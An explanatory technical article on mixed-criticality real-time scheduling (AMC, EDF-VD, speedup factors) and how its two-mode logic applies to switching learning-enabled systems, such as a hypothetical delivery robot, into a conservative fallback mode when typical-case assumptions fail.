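# Switching an AI system into a conservative mode when its typical-case assumptions fail

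## Normal mode, conservative mode and the assumption that separates them

Many systems that use machine learning have two modes. In normal mode, they rely on a learned component, meaning one trained on data, and deliver full performance. In conservative mode, they stop relying on that component and deliver less. For example, a driverless car slows down, or a chatbot passes a request to a weaker model. Normal mode depends on an assumption about how the learned component usually behaves. The engineering problem is to detect when that assumption has failed and switch to conservative mode before the failure does harm.

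Researchers in real-time computing, which deals with programs that must finish on time, have studied the same arrangement since 2007 under the name mixed-criticality scheduling. The uncertain quantity in their work is a program's running time, which is much simpler than whether a neural network has recognised a pedestrian. But the field has exact definitions, as well as proofs about when it is safe to switch between modes.

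### A delivery robot with two modes

A hypothetical delivery robot drives along pavements and uses a neural network to find pedestrians in its camera images. The network works well in dry daylight and badly in fog. Real computer vision systems have similar weaknesses. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes computer vision as weakest on distant objects, in low light and in rain, fog or snow, and as more error-prone in uncommon situations than in common ones.

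The robot's designers plan normal operation on the assumption that, in dry daylight, the network reports every pedestrian within five metres. This is the typical-case assumption, a statement about how a component behaves in all but pathological conditions. The envelope is the set of inputs, states and behaviours for which the designers mean the assumption to hold, in this case dry daylight on a pavement. The assumption can fail inside the envelope, for example if the network misses someone at noon on a dry pavement, and the network may still report everyone when the robot leaves the envelope to cross a foggy park.

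In normal mode the robot travels at 2 metres per second. In conservative mode it slows to 0.5 metres per second, ignores the network, and brakes for anything that an ultrasonic sensor detects within one metre. The controller that applies this fixed rule is the fallback. In other systems the fallback is a second model, a person or a written procedure. A monitor watches for the trigger, which is the observed event that starts the change. Here the monitor is a small program that measures the contrast of each image, and the trigger is four low-contrast images in a row. This monitor involves no learning. The National Academies warn that a monitor that does involve learning will make errors of its own.

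The mode change is the whole transition from one mode to the other. The switching delay is the time from the failure of the assumption until the fallback is effective. At ten images a second, the monitor needs 0.4 seconds and the fallback needs perhaps another 0.1 to take over the brakes, so the delay is about half a second.

Whether a half-second delay is acceptable depends on where the robot is. Suppose the robot brakes at 2 m/s², so from its full speed of 2 m/s it stops in 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre. A recoverable state is one from which the fallback can still guarantee safety, which at full speed means that nothing stands within 1 metre of this robot. If fog blinds the camera when a pedestrian is 1.5 metres ahead, the state is recoverable at that instant. But when the fallback takes over half a second later, the robot has travelled 1 metre and the pedestrian is 0.5 metres away, too close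 for the fallback to prevent a collision. The robot needed 2 clear metres when the assumption failed, 1 to cover the delay and 1 to stop.

Researchers treat this gap in different ways. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires designers to verify, before deployment, that the fallback can keep the system safe in every state where it might be activated, but assumes that the switch is instantaneous. Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines*, account for the delay by starting the switch that much earlier. Their chip can't interrupt a running task, so they have to allow for the full worst-case duration of any less critical task that has just begun.

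Two more terms describe the robot's functions. Criticality is the level of assurance against failure that a function requires. The braking software has to meet a strict standard, while the video link to a human operator only has to meet an ordinary one. Importance is how much a function is worth keeping at run time. A function can be high in one and low in the other. When the robot is creeping through fog, the video link may be the function its owner most wants to keep, despite its low criticality. A self-test report that shares code with the brakes has to meet their strict standard, even though the robot could do without the report for ten minutes. Bletsas, Awan and colleagues (2018) make this distinction in *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, and let importance alone decide which tasks keep running after a mode change. Much of the older literature conflates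 the two. In *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, Graydon and Bate complain that authors use both "criticality" and "mode" for several distinct things.

### Tasks and their time bounds

Real-time researchers describe the same problem inside the robot's computer in terms of tasks and jobs. A task is recurring work, and each occurrence is a job. The obstacle check is a task, and each new camera image releases one of its jobs. The period is the shortest interval between successive jobs, here 100 milliseconds. The deadline is the time by which a job must finish, here also 100 milliseconds after its release. When several jobs are waiting, the processor runs the one with the highest priority.

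To promise that every job will meet its deadline, engineers need to know how long each can take. The longest time a task could need is its worst-case execution time, which is usually unknown. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains why the available methods underestimate or overestimate it. Measurement covers only some of the possible runs, so it generally gives a figure that is too low. Analysis of the code covers all of them but relies on simplifications, so it gives a figure that is too high. Graydon and Bate cite some analysis results within 20 percent of the longest time observed, and others, on processors with several levels of cache memory, that were too high by 100 percent or more.

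*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) started the field with the observation that the more assurance engineers need that a task will never exceed its time bound, the larger they tend to make the bound. Aviation software has levels from A, where an error might destroy the aircraft, down to D, where an error causes inconvenience at worst. For a task at a low level, engineers might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests. At higher levels they might build special tests to provoke long runs, and at the highest they might trace paths through the code and count processor cycles. The same code therefore gets a larger bound when more depends on it.

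Vestal offered this as a conjecture about practice, and the accompanying data don't test it very well. In the one avionics system Vestal reported task by task, the four level A tasks had budgets 15 to 19 percent above their longest measured times, while the margins of the nine level D tasks ranged from 0 to 48 percent. Perhaps the testers had tested the level A tasks harder and so had already measured longer runs. Graydon and Bate think the conjecture almost certainly holds between simple measurement and sound code analysis, but they are less sure about other pairs of methods.

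Most later work keeps two bounds for each critical task, an optimistic one, C(LO), and a pessimistic one, C(HI). The obstacle check, for example, might have a C(LO) of 30 milliseconds and a C(HI) of 60. Bletsas and colleagues point out that C(LO) is a threshold for switching and need not be a true upper bound. If designers set it too low, the system switches often and loses functions each time, and if they set it too high, they waste processor time.

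### Why engineers plan for the typical case

Suppose that the robot's computer also compresses video for the operator, which takes 50 milliseconds in every 100. A designer who reserves the pessimistic time for the obstacle check needs 60 + 50 = 110 milliseconds out of every 100, and has to buy a faster processor or give up the video. With the optimistic bound the sum is 80 and both tasks fit. If an obstacle check does run past 30 milliseconds, the computer abandons the video and the check has all the time it could need. (In so small a case a higher priority for the obstacle check would protect it anyway. The harder cases, in which the less critical task has the tighter deadline, need the scheduling protocol of the next section.)

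Burns and Davis (2017) make the same point with processor cores in *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*. A safety-critical component needs two cores by the strict analysis and one by the ordinary analysis, and a less critical component needs one. Planning for the worst case therefore takes three cores. Two are enough if the system is allowed to drop the less critical component on the rare occasion when the safety-critical one needs both cores.

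The savings in real systems can be large. In the three production avionics systems that Vestal examined, engineers had reserved on average 21.4, 71.5 and 33.9 percent more time than the longest run they had measured, excluding a few extreme cases. In the third system, the reserved times took up 93.1 percent of the processor's capacity, while the longest measured times would have taken up 58.9 percent. More recently, Sprave and colleagues ran a driving workload on an AMD chip and let less critical tasks use processing units that would otherwise have been kept free for critical ones. Idle time fell by 65.5 percent and the chip completed twice as much of the less critical work, with an overhead below 0.8 percent.

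Pessimistic assumptions about a learned component make the system less useful. A robot that always drove as if in fog would need 33 minutes for a one-kilometre delivery that takes a little over 8 at full speed. It would be safe but too slow to attract customers. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020) therefore propose guaranteeing safety under all circumstances and optimising performance only for typical ones. Vestal's pessimistic bound on execution time is a ceiling, whereas theirs on a learned component's output is a floor, the least value that the output is sure to have. The floor for typical circumstances can come from wide testing. For the guaranteed floor, they want methods comparable to those used for execution times, which they call a major "ask" but see no way to avoid.

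The logic does not seem limited to time. In Burns and Davis (2022), *Mixed Criticality Systems*, Burns suggests that "multi-model systems" would have been a better name for the field, because its core idea is that one parameter has several interpretations, some more cautious than others.

### Three things that resemble a mode change

A planned change of phase is the change most easily confused with a switch to conservative mode. If a robot switches to night settings at eight every evening, it is following its timetable and no assumption has failed. Burns, in *System Mode Changes*, gives the examples of an aircraft going from taxiing to take-off and a car going from driver control to cruise control. Such phases recur regularly, and a system that is working properly should not abandon work when it moves between them. Burns classes the switch to conservative mode as graceful degradation, along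 with the "limp home" mode of a car whose engine sensor has failed.

Conservative mode must keep delivering some service, whereas a shutdown ends it. The robot could park and cut its motors, which may be a good response on a pavement, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop. In *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Burns, Davis and colleagues treat shutdown and restart as the most extreme responses, for failures too severe to handle by reducing service.

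Refusing a single output is a smaller step than either. The robot discards one blurred image and uses the next, or a language model declines one request and answers the following one as usual. Burns and colleagues describe a close analogue in control tasks, many of which can skip an occasional job with no loss of quality. They also show how skipping can lead to a mode change. In one of their examples, the system keeps running in full through three overruns, skips jobs from the fourth overrun to the sixth, and only then cuts back its less critical tasks.

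The original scheduling model fits the robot poorly in one respect. In the model's conservative mode, critical tasks continue with larger time allowances, the rest stop, and no new tasks start, whereas the robot switches to a different controller. Bletsas and colleagues allow for this with fail-safe tasks that start only after the mode change. Control engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simple, trusted one in a design called the Simplex architecture.

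### The guarantee and its five premises

*Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory* (Baruah and Burns, 2019) pairs each of the theory's guarantees with an assumption. If every job finishes within its C(LO), every job meets its deadline. If some job overruns its C(LO), every critical job still receives up to its C(HI) of processor time before its deadline, but the less critical jobs have no guarantee.

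Designers of such systems hardly expect the second case to occur. Burns describes the C(HI) values as figures that nobody expects to see at run time, included so that the analysis can require less hardware. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) reports that no current open-source embedded hypervisor (software that lets several systems share one processor) implements the switch. They use simpler methods such as fixed partitions and time windows. AI engineers can therefore borrow mainly proofs, with much less operating experience behind them. Some AI systems will also face the second case more regularly, since a delivery robot will meet fog several times a winter.

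The guarantee rests on five premises, and the sections that follow test each of them on learned components.

1. *The violation is observable at once.* A timer shows the moment at which a job has used up its C(LO) without finishing, and the system switches there and then.
2. *A trustworthy worst-case bound exists.* No critical job runs past its C(HI). Baruah and Burns class any behaviour beyond that as erroneous, and the guarantee doesn't extend to it.
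3. *The fallback has assurance of its own.* Engineers have verified whatever runs in conservative mode to the stricter standard, using the pessimistic bounds.
4. *Designers can rank the functions.* In *Elastic Scheduling for Graceful Degradation of Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2024) the ranking by importance is a strict order, in which every task stands above or below every other. It doesn't support addition, so it can't express that two minor tasks together outweigh a major one.
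5. *Violations do not strike everything together.* Critical tasks on a single processor can do without this premise, because engineers verify them for the case in which all of them need their C(HI) at once. Full service does depend on it. Burns and colleagues give an example of three jobs with a common deadline of 10 time units. The less critical job needs 4 units, and the two critical ones normally need 1 and 3 but may need 3 and 5. If either critical job overruns, the total is 10 and all three finish in time. If both do, it is 12, and the less critical job misses its deadline.

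## How a real-time processor changes mode, and what is proved about it

Adaptive Mixed Criticality (AMC) is a protocol of five rules for moving a single processor from normal to conservative mode without endangering its critical deadlines. *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2011) introduced AMC for fixed-priority systems, in which engineers rank the tasks in advance.

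1. The system starts in normal mode.
2. In normal mode the processor runs the waiting job with the highest priority, whatever its criticality, while a timer records how long each job has actually run.
3. If a job reaches its C(LO) without finishing, the system enters conservative mode at that instant.
4. In conservative mode the processor runs no low-criticality jobs, not even those already under way. High-criticality jobs continue in the same order of priority, and each may run for up to its C(HI).
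5. A further rule may return the system to normal mode, for instance when no high-criticality job is waiting.

Any job can trigger the switch, including a low-criticality one. The same paper analyses a simpler static scheme that has the timer but no modes. This scheme stops a low-criticality job that reaches its own C(LO) and otherwise lets every job run. So when a critical job overruns, the low-criticality jobs keep using processor time, even though they may miss their deadlines.

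The paper uses three jobs to show why dropping work helps. All three arrive at time 0, and the designer expects each to take 1 unit of time. One has low criticality and a deadline of 2. The other two are critical, have a deadline of 3.5, and could take up to 1.5 units each. If both critical jobs run first, the low-criticality job misses its deadline even when nothing overruns. If the low-criticality job runs before either critical job and every job takes its maximum time, the work takes 4 units and a critical job is late.

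AMC avoids this by running one critical job, then the low-criticality job, then the second critical job. If the first critical job finishes by time 1, the low-criticality job runs from 1 to 2, and the second critical job still has the 1.5 units of time it might need. If the first critical job hasn't finished by time 1, the system drops the low-criticality job, and the critical jobs finish at 1.5 and 3.

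To find a workable priority order, engineers fill the lowest priority first and work upwards. At each step they need to try only two of the remaining tasks, the low-criticality task and the high-criticality task that have the longest deadlines in their groups. For 20 tasks this takes at most 39 checks, although there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

### Three response-time checks

A task's response time is the longest time from the arrival of one of its jobs to the job's completion, including any wait for higher-priority work. If it is no longer than the deadline, the task is safe. AMC needs three such calculations. The first is for normal mode:

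R(LO) = C(LO) + Σ ⌈R(LO) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(LO), summed over every higher-priority task j

Tⱼ is the period of task j, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so ⌈R(LO) / Tⱼ⌉ is the number of jobs of task j that can arrive while the job in question is waiting or running. Since R(LO) appears on both sides of the equation, engineers start with a guess, such as C(LO), and recalculate until the answer stops changing.

The second check is for a system already in conservative mode. It has the same form, but with the pessimistic bounds and without the low-criticality tasks:

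R(HI) = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R(HI) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI), summed over the higher-priority critical tasks j

The third covers a job that is in progress when the switch comes. It counts the critical work at its pessimistic length and adds the low-criticality work that may have run before the switch:

R\* = C(HI) + Σ ⌈R\* / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI) + Σ ⌈R(LO) / Tₖ⌉ × Cₖ(LO), where j runs over the higher-priority critical tasks and k over the higher-priority low-criticality tasks

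The last term contains R(LO) rather than R\* because a switch can affect a job only if it comes before the job has finished, and in normal mode the job finishes within R(LO). Low-criticality jobs that arrive later than that never run, so they can't delay the job. Baruah and colleagues call this third check AMC-rtb, for "response-time bound".

### Two tasks that fit in each mode and fail between them

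Suppose task A has low criticality and the higher priority. It runs for 2 units, and its period and deadline are both 5. Task B is critical, with a period and deadline of 10, a C(LO) of 4 and a C(HI) of 7. Reserving worst-case time for both would take 2/5 + 7/10 = 110 percent of the processor. Giving B the higher priority doesn't help, because A would then wait 4 units and finish at time 6, after its deadline.

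Each mode passes its own check. B's response time is 4 + ⌈8/5⌉ × 2 = 8 in normal mode and 7 in conservative mode, where A no longer runs, and both are below B's deadline of 10. The third check fails because it gives 7 + ⌈8/5⌉ × 2 = 11. The middle column below shows how B misses its deadline when both tasks release a job at time 0 and B needs its full 7 units. The right-hand column shows the same run with B's threshold cut from 4 to 3.

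| Time | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A runs | A runs |
| 2–5 | B runs for 3 units | B runs for 3 units and the system switches at 5 |
| 5–7 | A's second job runs | B runs |
| 7–8 | B reaches 4 units and the system switches at 8 | B runs |
| 8–9 | B runs | B runs and finishes at 9 |
| 9–11 | B runs and finishes at 11, one unit late | |

With a threshold of 4, the switch at time 8 comes too late to help. A has already used 4 of the 10 units, which leaves 6, and B needs 7. Engineers who kept this threshold and these priorities would need a processor 10 percent faster. Worst-case reservation requires the same processor, so the mode change would not let them use a slower one.

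The lower threshold works because B reaches it at time 5, just as A's second job arrives, and the system drops that job before it starts. Any threshold between 3 and 4 lets A's second job in first, and B again finishes at 11. (At a threshold of 3, putting B first would also just work, since A would finish exactly at its deadline of 5.)

The lower threshold can make A lose jobs needlessly. Under the old threshold, a run of B that needs 3.5 units would have finished at 7.5, and A's second job would have been completed before then. Now the same run triggers a switch and A loses that job, though nothing was in danger. If the units are milliseconds and one run of B in a thousand needs between 3 and 4, the system makes a needless switch every ten seconds on average.

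Burns and Davis credit *Mode Changes in Priority Pre-emptive Scheduled Systems* (Tindell, Burns and Wellings, 1992) with the general lesson that a system can meet all its deadlines in every mode and still miss one while changing modes. The delivery robot had the same problem, since it needed more clear space during the switch than in either mode.

In ordinary mode changes, the problem usually comes from unfinished jobs left over from the old mode. *Global Scheduling of Multi-Mode Real-Time Applications upon Multiprocessor Platforms* (Nélis, Meumeu Yomsi and colleagues, 2011) describes how these jobs compete with the first jobs of the new mode. The check for the new mode did not account for them, so the processor can be overloaded for a while. AMC avoids this form of overload by stopping low-criticality jobs at once and starting no new tasks. B is still late because one of its jobs spans the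 change. A was given its time on the assumption that B would need 4 units, but B needed 7.

It is hard to judge by intuition whether these transitions are safe. In Burns's example, a task goes from needing 6 units of time in every 20 to needing 3 in every 10. Its share of the processor stays at 30 percent, but the change can make other tasks miss their deadlines. Nélis and colleagues report that even a published method for checking transitions passed some systems that could fail, and that other researchers showed this only three years later.

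### How cautious the transition check is

In the example of A and B, the bound of 11 is exact because the run in the table reaches it. In larger systems, the AMC-rtb bound can be well above any response time that could occur. Baruah and colleagues give an example with three tasks. A low-criticality task needs 1 unit in every 2. One critical task needs 1 unit in every 10, or 5 at worst, and a second critical task, with the lowest priority, needs 20 units in every 100. Its response time is 50 in normal mode and 40 in conservative mode.

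For the change between modes, AMC-rtb gives a response-time bound of 90, within the deadline of 100. (The paper prints 85, which Burns and Davis later corrected.) The static scheme can't guarantee that the system meets its deadlines. A finer check, AMC-max, calculates the response time for each moment at which the switch might do the most harm and takes the longest, 59. The longest response constructed by hand in the paper is 52.

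They reached a response time of 52 only by making one job of the middle task arrive 4 units late. When that task's jobs arrive as often as allowed, the longest response time is 50. So a tester who loads the system as heavily as possible may never see the worst transition. They conclude that an exact analysis of AMC is unlikely to be practical, because it would have to cover every pattern of arrivals. Burns and Davis describe the wider problem of deciding whether any scheduler could handle a given mixed-criticality system as strongly NP-hard, even with two levels of criticality. That in effect rules out a fast exact test. Engineers therefore use tests that pass only safe systems but may also fail some safe ones.

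### Early deadlines for critical work

A second family of schedulers lets priorities vary from job to job. One of them, earliest deadline first (EDF), always runs the waiting job with the nearest deadline. On one processor, EDF meets every deadline for ordinary tasks whose deadlines equal their periods, as long as the tasks together need no more than 100 percent of the processor's time.

That result fails once tasks have two time bounds. *Preemptive Uniprocessor Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Sporadic Task Systems* (Baruah, Bonifaci and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a low-criticality task needs 2 units in every 4, and a critical task normally needs 1 unit in every 6 but can need 5. The load is 67 percent in normal mode and 83 percent in conservative mode. But EDF runs the low-criticality job first because its deadline is nearer. If the critical job then needs 5 units, it finishes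 at time 7, one unit late. If the critical job had run first, the scheduler would have detected the overrun at time 1, early enough to drop the other job.

The remedy is to give critical jobs artificially early deadlines in normal mode, so that they run sooner and any overrun shows up sooner. After a switch, the scheduler drops the low-criticality jobs and goes back to the real deadlines. This is EDF-VD, for "EDF with virtual deadlines". Baruah, Bonifaci and colleagues (2012), in *The preemptive uniprocessor scheduling of mixed-criticality implicit-deadline sporadic task systems*, multiply the deadline of every critical task by the same factor x, between 0 and 1, and prove that the system is safe if x satisfies two conditions:

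U_L + U_H(LO) / x ≤ 1

x × U_L + U_H(HI) ≤ 1

U_L is the share of the processor that the low-criticality tasks need. U_H(LO) and U_H(HI) are the shares that the critical tasks need under their optimistic and pessimistic bounds. The first condition protects normal mode, where shorter deadlines make the critical tasks more demanding. The second protects critical jobs during and after the switch. A smaller x makes the second condition easier to satisfy because low-criticality work is then less likely to run before a critical job.

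For tasks A and B the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. The first condition requires x to be at least 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the second requires it to be at most 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. With x at 0.67, the second sum is 0.967, so the system passes. B's virtual deadline is then about 6.7. A's second job arrives at time 5 with a deadline of 10, so B keeps the processor and reaches 4 units at time 6. If B needs more than that, the system switches and B finishes at 9. If B needs only its usual 4 units, it finishes at 6 and A's second job runs from 6 to 8. EDF-VD therefore lets B meet its deadline without a lower threshold and the needless switches that would cause.

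The paper suggests choosing x between its two limits, perhaps midway, to leave some margin for jobs that arrive irregularly. It also proves that EDF-VD can handle any system that worst-case reservation can. EDF-VD can often handle much heavier loads. If low-criticality tasks take 60 percent of the processor and critical tasks normally take 20 percent, worst-case reservation works only if the critical tasks never need more than 40 percent, while EDF-VD works if they never need more than 70 percent.

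The transition needs no check of its own if the critical tasks take no time in normal mode, as with a fallback that has nothing to do until something goes wrong. The factor x is then zero, and Baruah and colleagues show that the system is safe whenever each mode is safe separately. A critical job gets the processor as soon as it arrives, and if it needs any time, the system switches immediately, before low-criticality work has used any of the time the job has until its deadline. The robot's fallback controller is also idle in normal mode, but the result doesn't cover it, because half a second passes before the system acts on the fog.

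### What a speedup factor of 4/3 means

Researchers compare schedulers with an imaginary clairvoyant one, which knows before the system starts whether any job will overrun. A scheduler's speedup factor is the smallest number f such that the scheduler can handle, on a processor f times as fast, any set of tasks the clairvoyant one can handle. For EDF-VD with two levels of criticality, the factor is 4/3, so if neither mode needs more than 75 percent of the processor, EDF-VD will meet every deadline covered by the guarantee.

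The hardest case for the proof is when both modes need a share q of the processor. An x that meets both conditions then exists if U_L² − U_L + (1 − q) is not negative. At q = 3/4 this expression equals (U_L − 1/2)², which is never negative. At any higher q it is negative when low-criticality tasks take about half of the processor.

Baruah and colleagues prove that no scheduler without foresight can do better. Their example has a low-criticality task that needs slightly more than 1 unit of processor time in every 2, and a critical task that needs slightly more than 1 unit in every 4, or 3 at worst. Two jobs arrive together. If the scheduler starts with the low-criticality job and the critical one needs 3 units, the critical job finishes just after its deadline of 4. If it starts with the critical job and nothing overruns, the low-criticality job finishes just after its deadline of 2. A clairvoyant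 scheduler would know which job to run first, and each mode needs only slightly more than 75 percent of the processor.

The factor therefore measures how much faster the processor must be to make up for not knowing the future, in the worst case over all possible sets of tasks. A particular system may need less than a third more speed. Tasks A and B load the processor to 80 percent in normal mode, above the 75 percent line, yet EDF-VD schedules them with no extra speed. The factor rises as the model becomes more general. Baruah and colleagues prove a factor of 2 for three levels of criticality, and about 1.87 for two levels with deadlines that can differ from the periods. Burns and Davis note that the obvious policy of ranking every critical job above every low-criticality one has no finite speedup factor.

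Other schedulers can still do better in particular cases than one with a good worst-case factor. *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (2020) calls the EDF-VD analysis very pessimistic even for two levels, partly because every critical task must share one factor x. In 2012, Ekberg and Yi developed a method that sets a separate virtual deadline for each task. In reply, Baruah and colleagues point out that such methods take longer to compute, have no speedup bound, and have been shown to do better only on artificial sets of tasks.

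### How the protocols compare on random task sets

The evidence for AMC is similar. In 2011 Baruah and colleagues generated random sets of 20 tasks, with periods from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. On average half the tasks were critical, and every C(HI) was twice the corresponding C(LO). They made 1,000 sets at each level of load from 2.5 to 97.5 percent and counted how many passed each scheme's test.

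Ranking tasks strictly by criticality did worst. Vestal's original method, which has no timer, did better, and the static scheme with a timer did much better than Vestal's. AMC-rtb improved significantly on the static scheme. AMC-max did slightly better still and came close to the upper limit for fixed-priority methods. The methods kept this order across different ratios of C(HI) to C(LO), shares of critical tasks and numbers of tasks. The extra gain from AMC-max was described in the study as "small but useful". Burns and Davis later judged that the gain was not significant and that the simpler AMC-rtb test is effective in most cases.

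In a similar comparison by its designers, EDF-VD's advantage over worst-case reservation grew with the ratio between the pessimistic and optimistic bounds. This makes sense because a mode change saves most when the worst case is far from the usual one. By the same logic, a learned component whose worst output is far below its typical output would benefit most.

All these experiments count systems that pass a test before deployment. They don't measure how often a system would change mode in service or how much low-criticality work it would lose. Tasks A and B pass AMC-rtb once the threshold is 3, so they would count as a success even if they changed mode every ten seconds.

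### What the theorems assume

Besides the premises about time bounds, the proofs assume an idealised machine with a single processor that can interrupt any job at any instant with no overhead. They also assume that successive jobs of a task arrive at least one period apart. AMC further assumes that the switch happens exactly when a job reaches its C(LO). With the threshold at 3, tasks A and B can tolerate some lateness. If A kept running for 1 unit after time 5, B would finish exactly at its deadline of 10, but if A ran any longer, B would miss it.

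The tasks must also be independent, sharing only the processor. In practice, a low-criticality job may hold a lock on data that a critical job needs. Burns notes that the system must then either recover the data or let the job run until it releases them, so the mode change isn't truly immediate. Santy, Nelissen and Goossens (2013) warn in *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms* that killing a job partway through can leave data inconsistent, while letting it finish can temporarily overload the processor.

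The timer and the code that drops jobs need as much assurance as the most critical task. Baruah and colleagues treat this as crucial because the calculations hold only if low-criticality jobs stop when they should. The requirement is fairly easy to meet for a timer, which is simple and already common in safety-critical computers, but would be much harder to meet for a monitor that had to judge whether a neural network's output was sound.

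The 2011 paper on AMC analyzes only one change, from normal to conservative mode. With three levels of criticality, a second change can begin before the first is complete, and the paper leaves that case to later work. It also leaves out the return to normal mode. EDF-VD's designers explain that certification doesn't require a return, because the analysis for low-criticality tasks assumes that no overrun happens, and the analysis for critical tasks doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

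## Relying on typical behaviour while keeping a guaranteed recovery

The scheduling results use two bounds on how long a task runs. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same idea to the quality of a learned component's output. Their model lets a system use a learned component that usually does well, as long as the system could still reach its goal after the component's worst possible output.

### A computation in stages

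The model describes a computation as a series of stages. At each stage the system picks one of several implementations, some learned and some conventional. Each implementation takes time and yields a value, which measures its contribution to the goal. The computation is correct, and therefore safe, if the values add up to at least a target V. The system should take the quickest of the safe choices.

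Engineers describe each implementation by three numbers:

- v, the worst-case value, is the least it can ever yield.
- vT, the typical value, is the least it yields in all but pathological runs.
- c, the duration, is the longest it can take.

Engineers can measure vT, but they have to prove v, because the computation may miss its target if they set v too high. If they set vT too high, the computation may take longer than planned but still reaches its target.

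The paper illustrates the model with two stages and a target of 10. It gives the numbers no physical meaning, but suppose the delivery robot has to survey 10 metres of pavement before it sets off. It does this in two passes, with the second starting where the first stopped. Value is then the distance surveyed in metres, and duration is in milliseconds.

| Pass | Method | v | vT | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
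| First | Slow | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| First | Fast | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | Slow | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Second | Medium | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Second | Fast | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Before each stage, the system needs to know how much value the later stages can guarantee. This quantity, Δ, is the sum of the highest v available at each later stage. After the first pass Δ is 7, because the slow second pass always surveys at least 7 metres. After the second pass Δ is 0. An implementation is safe to run if

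v + Δ ≥ r

where r is the part of the target that remains. Both methods are safe for the first pass, since 6 + 7 = 13 and 4 + 7 = 11 are both at least 10. In the last pass Δ is 0, so the method must guarantee the whole remainder by itself.

This check serves the same purpose as the transition check in AMC. Before starting a stage, the system accounts for the stage's worst result, so a bad result can't leave the later stages with more work than they can guarantee to complete.

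### Planning for the worst case and for the typical case

To choose among the safe implementations, engineers fill in a table before deployment, working backwards from the last stage. The worst-case table W gives the shortest time that the system can guarantee if it still needs value r from stage i onwards:

W(i, r) = the smallest value of c + W(i + 1, r − v) over the safe implementations of stage i

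The typical-case table T uses the same safety check but subtracts the typical value:

T(i, r) = the smallest value of c + T(i + 1, r − vT) over the safe implementations of stage i

After the last stage, both tables contain 0 if nothing remains of the target and infinity if something does.

For the robot's second pass the two tables agree. A remainder of up to 3 metres takes 10 milliseconds, a remainder of 4 takes 20, and a remainder of 5 to 7 takes 50. They disagree about the first pass:

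| First pass | Worst-case table | Typical-case table |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 metres remain: 30 + 20 = 50 | 3 metres remain: 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Fast | 6 metres remain: 10 + 50 = 60 | 4 metres remain: 10 + 20 = 30 |

The worst-case plan starts with the slow method and never takes more than 50 milliseconds. The typical-case plan starts with the fast method and usually takes 30. If the fast method surveys less than 6 metres, the robot then runs the slow second pass. This brings the total to 60 milliseconds, but the robot still surveys at least 11 metres.

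The guarantee covers the distance surveyed but not the time taken. A robot that had to finish within 55 milliseconds could not use the typical-case plan, even though the plan usually takes 30. Agrawal and colleagues treat duration only as a measure of performance, so a system with a hard deadline also needs a condition on the worst-case duration.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but computing the tables is practical when the target is a moderate whole number. The work grows with the number of stages, the number of implementations per stage and the target. Ten stages with five implementations each and a target of 1,000 need about 50,000 steps, all of which are done before deployment. While the system runs, it only measures the value obtained so far and looks up the next choice.

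### How often the assumption can fail before the plan stops paying

Let p be the probability that the fast first pass yields less than its typical value. The typical-case plan takes 30 + 30p milliseconds on average. The worst-case plan takes 50 milliseconds if the robot fixes both methods in advance. The typical-case plan is therefore faster on average when p is below 2/3.

A fairer comparison lets the worst-case plan adapt too. If the slow first pass surveys its typical 7 metres, only 3 remain, so the robot can use the fast second pass and finish in 40 milliseconds. If the slow method falls short as often as the fast one, this plan takes 40 + 10p milliseconds on average, and the break-even point drops to p = 1/2. If the slow method is conventional and never falls short, the adaptive plan always takes 40 milliseconds, and the typical-case plan is faster on average only when p is below 1/3.

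These thresholds are far above the violation rates a designer would accept as "typical". When the violation rate is 1 percent for both methods, the typical-case plan averages 30.3 milliseconds and the adaptive worst-case plan averages 40.1.

However, violations may cluster. During an hour of fog, the fast method might fall short every time, so each survey would take 60 milliseconds, while the worst-case plan would need at most 50. A robot could reduce this delay by using the worst-case table until the fog lifts. That would be a full mode change, whereas the original model only adjusts the remaining stages of the current computation.

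### What the simulations measured

Agrawal and colleagues compared the plans on random computations in which each stage offered one conventional and one learned implementation. The learned one had a lower guaranteed value, but its typical value was 2 to 10 times that. With five stages, the adaptive worst-case plan took 17 to 78 percent longer on average than the typical-case plan, depending on how demanding the target was. In a second set, with 5 to 100 stages, it took 38 to 74 percent longer.

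In these runs every implementation returned exactly its typical value, so the results show the gain when the assumption always holds but do not measure the losses caused by violations. The paper calls the evaluation "very preliminary".

An earlier simulation did include bad results. In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2020) drew values and durations at random for 100 computations, each with ten stages and five implementations per stage, and ran each computation 500 times. They set each "typical" value to the average, so with their symmetric distribution about half of the results fell below it. This is a much weaker sense of "typical" than the one defined above. The adaptive strategies were still up to 10 times as fast as a baseline that always chose the implementation with the highest guaranteed value.

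In the earlier study, always picking the safe implementation with the shortest typical duration did almost as well as the optimal typical-case strategy, but in the later one, picking the safe implementation with the shortest duration took 4.8 to 6.5 times as long as the optimum. Picking the safe implementation with the highest typical value per unit of time came within 14 percent of the optimum in the later study. A designer would have to test such rules on the intended workload, as the later paper recommends. Neither study used a real learned component.

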